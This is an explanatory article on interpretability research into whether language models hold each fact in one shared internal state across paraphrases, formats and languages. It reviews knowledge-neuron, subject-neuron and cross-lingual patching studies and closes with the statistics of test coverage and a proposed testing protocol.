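Some researchers hold that a model stores each fact in a few "knowledge neurons" in its MLP layers. If so, every wording of the fact should depend on the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They identified the neurons for each wording separately and then measured the overlap:

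- consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

Suppose one wording of a fact leads to neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, another to 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another to 4, 7, 8 and 9. Two of the nine neurons appear more than once, so consistency is 2/9, or 0.22. A common factor would have to appear every time, and only neuron 4 does. Chen and colleagues counted neurons that appear more than once, rather than every time, so that occasional mistakes in finding neurons would not make a fact look inconsistent.

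They used three methods of finding neurons and called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold.

| Model | Facts that all three methods class as inconsistent (%) | Average score of consistent facts | Average score of inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42 | 0.21 to 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 0.16 to 0.19 | 0.03 |

With a threshold calculated from the spread of the scores, the proportions were 53%, 70% and 70%, so the rise from Llama 2 to Llama 3 depends on the choice of threshold. Even the consistent facts had low scores, with at most a quarter of their neurons, on average, serving more than one wording.

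Chen and colleagues then erased the neurons for one wording and asked the question in other ways. In Llama 3 8B, the success score for consistent facts was about the same on the original wording (0.28) as on the others (0.30). For inconsistent facts, it was 0.34 on the original wording and 0.04 on the others. The neurons for all the wordings together form a bundle, like List's block of entries for B. Erasing them all raised the 0.04 to 0.40, but it also lowered the score for unrelated questions from 0.90 to 0.50 and roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

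These results depend on how well the methods find the right neurons. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, which estimates each neuron's influence on the answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats one of them on 20 prompts about different facts and finds many of the same neurons nearly every time. Switching off the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points, although the probability should have fallen if those neurons stored the fact. *Darkness Visible* concludes that the neurons route information that attention has supplied. If many of the neurons that Chen and colleagues found do the same, their results show that the routes vary with the wording, but not whether the routes start from one shared state.

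### Separate parts for separate formats

The format of a question can matter as much as its wording. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using copies of the model that its developers published from many stages. Suppose the model can complete "The capital city of France is" and can handle multiple-choice questions in general. If both formats draw on one stored fact, it should also pick Paris from a list of four cities. Elhelo and colleagues checked 1,031 predictions of this kind across six formats, and 47.9% failed. The failure rate was 50.3% in a model with 32 billion weights.

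They also searched four other models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that matter for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set for a country's official language cut accuracy on the targeted question by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

A part that handled multiple-choice questions in general would not have met these conditions, because removing it would have harmed the model's answers about other facts too. Each set seems to be specific to one fact in one format. But the search favored sets whose removal did not affect the other formats, so it would have missed a state shared across formats even if the model had one.

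Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for a shared state at the subject's name. For each of 200 well-known subjects, they chose the MLP neuron that was most strongly and steadily active across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and the name of Paris led to the same neuron in several languages.

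Multiplying the activation of the Obama neuron by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a check of this kind. Yona and colleagues also replaced the subject's name in each question with "X" and activated the subject's neuron at that position. The right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron. They tried a range of activation strengths for each subject and used the best one, which may overstate the result. The effects were weaker in the other six models.

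The Obama neuron could be a common factor for facts about Obama in general, but not for any single fact, since changing it should affect the network's answers about his birthplace as well as his wife. Some neurons are even less specific, such as the one shared by the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

These findings may be compatible with those of Elhelo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. A model could recognise the subject through one early neuron and then use later parts that vary with the wording and the format. That would also help explain why ROME, which edits what a layer returns at the subject's name, did well on rewordings. But the evidence for the two halves of this account comes mostly from different models.

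### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Translating a prompt changes it more than rewording does, because the two versions may have no tokens in common. In the paper that traced the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three traces shared a core in which features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language and selected the word for the answer.

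Three swaps supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for smallness with English features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym features had to be raised to six times their original strength, although in every language they began to take effect at about four times. One would expect a similar threshold in each language if all three prompts used the same mechanism.

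The sharing was incomplete. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only ten had enough influence to remain in all three simplified traces. Davies's test concerns those ten, because a common factor has to help produce the output, not just be active. The features for largeness were also often connected more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

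In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) moved concepts between languages in Llama 2 7B. They gave the model one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the vector at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

| Layer of the copied vector | Most probable answer |
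|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

The model thus determines the output language before the concept, and an experimenter can change the language alone. To change the concept alone, Dumas and colleagues instead copied the vectors at the word to be translated, starting at any layer up to layer 15 and continuing through the last layer. The model then produced the Chinese word for "book".

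They also averaged the vectors for one concept over five source prompts in different languages. In Llama 2 7B and several other models, the averaged vector made the right translation more probable. This is what we would expect if the models represent a concept separately from its language. For example, suppose "book" is (4, 3) in German and (4, −3) in Spanish, where the first number represents the concept and the second represents the language. The average, (4, 0), keeps the concept and cancels the language. If a model mixed the two together, averaging should garble the concept.

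This is good evidence for a shared concept, but it doesn't rule out separate paths. If each of the five languages had its own path to the Chinese word, the average might send a weaker signal down all five, and the signals could add up to the right answer. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. They also tested only simple concepts, and a model that can translate "tower" in every language may still know the Eiffel Tower's location in only some of them.

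### Facts that a model knows in one language

Fierro and Søgaard (2022) found in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* that two early models often changed their answers when the wording changed in English, and did so even more in 45 other languages.

To test whether a fact transfers from one language to another, researchers need to know which languages it appeared in during training. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model trained on English text about certain subjects and Persian text that never mentioned them. The model scored 39.9% on Persian questions about facts it had learned in English, compared with an expected 26.0% without any transfer. If the 26.0% reflects lucky guesses, only about 19% of the facts transferred, since (39.9 − 26.0) / (100 − 26.0) = 0.19.

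Models sometimes answer a question better in another language than in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares models' answers to regional questions asked in English and in the region's own language. When a model answered a region-specific question correctly in only one of the two, that language was the regional one in 61% to 73% of cases for frontier models and 36% to 61% for models with published weights. These shares don't measure how common such mismatches are, but a test in English alone would miss some of what these models can recall.

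Much of the difficulty seems to be in recognising names. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports no significant gap between languages that share a script, after allowing for question difficulty and the models' reading ability. Accuracy was 13% lower when the scripts differed. Writing the name in its original language at the start of the model's English reasoning helped most with the cross-script questions. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) likewise finds that models rarely answer consistently unless they match up the names of the things they are asked about.

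Other errors arise near the output. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Multilinguality* that multilingual models represent facts independently of language through most of their layers and switch to a particular language only in the last few. When the switch fails, the model can give a wrong answer in one language to a question it answers correctly in others. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also treats many of these errors as failures to access knowledge the model has, and reports that searching for an answer in several languages improves recall.

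A model could have one state for the Eiffel Tower's location and still fail in Persian, either because the Persian name doesn't activate that state or because the last layers fail to turn "Paris" into the Persian word. The model would then use the state for only some of the inputs that depend on the fact, but those inputs would still share one state rather than rely on separate memories.

### Why a failed test is ambiguous

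An intervention may also miss a common factor in the network. One reason is self-repair, in which other components compensate for a damaged one. Suppose one component adds 8 to the score for "Paris", and a later component adds 6 only if the first is deleted. Deleting the first component then lowers the score by only 2, although it contributed 8 in the undamaged model.

Elhelo and colleagues measured a slower kind of recovery, which happened while a model wrote out its reasoning. They removed the parts of Gemma 2 9B that served one format for asking which country a landmark is in. Accuracy on that format fell by between 20% and 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. They then left those parts in place and removed the parts that served another format. This lowered direct accuracy on the first format by at most 8%, but accuracy after reasoning by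 11% to 31%, so the reasoning had also been using parts that served other formats. An experimenter who let the model reason would therefore underestimate how much its direct answers depended on the removed parts.

Feature absorption can also hide a common factor. Researchers train sparse autoencoders and similar tools to describe a model's state with as few active features as possible. Suppose one feature stands for "in Paris" and another for "Eiffel Tower". Since the tower is always in Paris, the tool can use one fewer active feature if "Eiffel Tower" also carries the information about the city. The "in Paris" feature is then active for the Louvre and the Sacré Coeur but not for the tower. Changing it would not change where the model places the tower, even if the model itself represented the city of all three landmarks along one direction.

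The three prompts in the antonym experiment had the same meaning, so one would expect a multilingual feature to be active for all of them. But seven of the 27 multilingual features (26%) were inactive for at least one. Absorption by features for a single language could explain this, as could a slight difference in how the model represents smallness in Chinese. The count alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

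Each explanation of a failure suggests a further experiment:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The prompt never engages the state | Copy the state from a prompt that does engage it |
| A backup restores the answer | Swap in a new value instead of deleting, and hold later components at their original values |
| A narrower feature has taken over | Copy the whole vector, or look for features active only on the prompts that failed |
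| The last layers produce the wrong word | Read the scores at an earlier layer, or ask for the answer in another language |

If the failure survives all of these checks, separate states become the more likely explanation.

### Why a passed test is limited

Nobody can list all the ways to ask where the Eiffel Tower is, because there is no end to the wordings, languages and spelling mistakes. This adds to the difficulty of deciding which consequences belong to the dependent set. Researchers usually fill in templates instead. Yona and colleagues, for example, combined the frame "The ... of ..." with 100 attributes, including "market share" and "main competitor". Such prompts are easy to produce in large numbers, but they include some that few people would write, such as "The market share of Barack Obama".

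A template can also affect the answer by itself. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) measures how often 31 models give a memorised answer when the prompt contains a conflicting one. Changing only the phrasing of the question could shift that rate by up to 95 percentage points. A swap that works with one template may therefore fail with another for reasons unrelated to the stored fact.

The experimenter also has to decide what to do with prompts that the model answered wrongly before the intervention. Yona and colleagues tested the neurons only on questions for which the model already ranked the right answer in its top five, which left 109 of 262. Counting the other 153 as failures would have lowered their score from 63% to 26%.

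Leaving out prompts that the model answered wrongly before the intervention fits Davies's definition, which concerns only the transitions that follow the pattern. But if a model can place the tower in English and not in Persian, this rule removes the Persian prompts, and coverage of the rest may be perfect. Keeping them in would attribute to the intervention gaps that were already there. The clearest solution is to report both the share of prompts that the model answered correctly beforehand and the coverage among those prompts. Specificity needs no such rule, because an answer outside the dependent set should stay the same whether or not it was right.

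### How many prompts are enough

Nanda and colleagues could run the network that adds modulo 113 on all 12,769 inputs. For a language model, the experimenter has to sample prompts and work out which failure rates the results rule out. If the prompts are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When all *n* do pass, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

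With 300 paraphrases and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, so coverage is probably at least 99%. Detecting rare side effects takes far larger samples. If an intervention changes one in every 10,000 unrelated answers, a test with 300 unrelated prompts would miss this 97% of the time. Bringing the bound down to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. No sample can establish that the rate is zero, as the strict test requires.

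The bound applies only to the kind of prompt that the experimenter drew at random. If all 300 were English sentences, it does not cover Persian ones.

It also assumes that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence, but related prompts often pass or fail together. *User as Engram* (2026) wrote each of four facts into a model using one wording, then tested five other wordings of each. Half of the 20 tests succeeded, mainly those whose wording ended in the same tokens as the original. A researcher who tested only wordings with that ending would have seen no failures, however many she tried.

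Suppose the 300 paraphrases consist of ten sentence endings with 30 variations each. If all the variations of an ending pass or fail together, the experimenter has only ten independent trials. The bound is then 26%. (At such small numbers, 3/*n* is slightly too high, so this figure comes from the exact formula.) In less extreme cases, a common approximation gives the effective number of trials as

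*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *r* is the correlation between their results. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are worth about 77 independent ones, and the bound is 3.9%. If no prompt fails, the results provide no estimate of *r*, so the experimenter has to assume a value or take it from earlier tests.

Translations raise the same problem. Putting 30 wordings into ten languages gives 300 prompts, but if the network's success depends mainly on the script, the languages that use the Latin alphabet may together count as little more than one trial.

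### A test protocol

A test of whether one state serves a fact could proceed as follows:

1. Before intervening, write down the fact, the variable *V*, the new value and the answer that each prompt should then receive. Set out which formats, languages and consequences belong to the dependent set.
2. Collect prompts from several people and from ordinary text as well as from templates. Group them by format, language, script and sentence ending. Keep some whole groups out of the search for *V*, so that the final test includes unfamiliar kinds of prompt.
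3. Run the unchanged model on every prompt several times. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes 20 samples for each fact in each language, with randomised templates, which separates a stable error from an unlucky sample. Record which prompts the model answers correctly, and apply the rule chosen for the others.
4. Copy in a value of *V* that the model produces for another subject, at its natural strength. Change each part of *V* separately too, to rule out a bundle.
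5. Make the same change to other variables of the same size, and run the whole search on an untrained copy of the model. Neither should give similar results.
6. Measure specificity on other facts about the same subject, on similar subjects and on a large random sample of unrelated prompts. Include prompts that mention the subject but ask about something else, since these exposed the "loud facts" that ROME created.
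7. Investigate each failure with the checks for self-repair, absorption and errors near the input or output. Keep the original result in the score.
8. Report coverage for each group, with an upper bound based on the effective number of trials. Search separately for difficult prompts. One repeatable failure is enough to refute the strict claim, but a search that finds none doesn't yield a failure rate.

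Suppose an experimenter follows these steps and gives the Eiffel Tower the Colosseum's value for location. She tries 300 prompts and gets these results:

| Group | Correct before the swap | Changed to "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| English sentences to complete | 60/60 | 60/60 |
| English open questions | 60/60 | 60/60 |
| English multiple choice | 58/60 | 20/58 |
| French open questions | 57/60 | 57/57 |
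| Persian open questions | 15/60 | 3/15 |

Overall coverage is 200/250, or 80%, but it varies widely by prompt type. The factor worked on every completion and open question in English and French, and on only about a third of the multiple-choice questions. There are too few usable Persian prompts to support a conclusion.

The three successful groups contain 177 prompts, so the upper bound on their failure rate would be 1.7% if the prompts were independent, but it is 22% if they come from only 12 families of wording whose prompts pass or fail together. She picked out these groups after seeing the results, so she should repeat the test on new wordings before claiming that they share a common factor. For the multiple-choice questions, she could copy the Colosseum's value into later layers and into the position of each listed city. If the answers then changed to "Rome", the original swap had probably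 missed a state the network uses to answer those questions.
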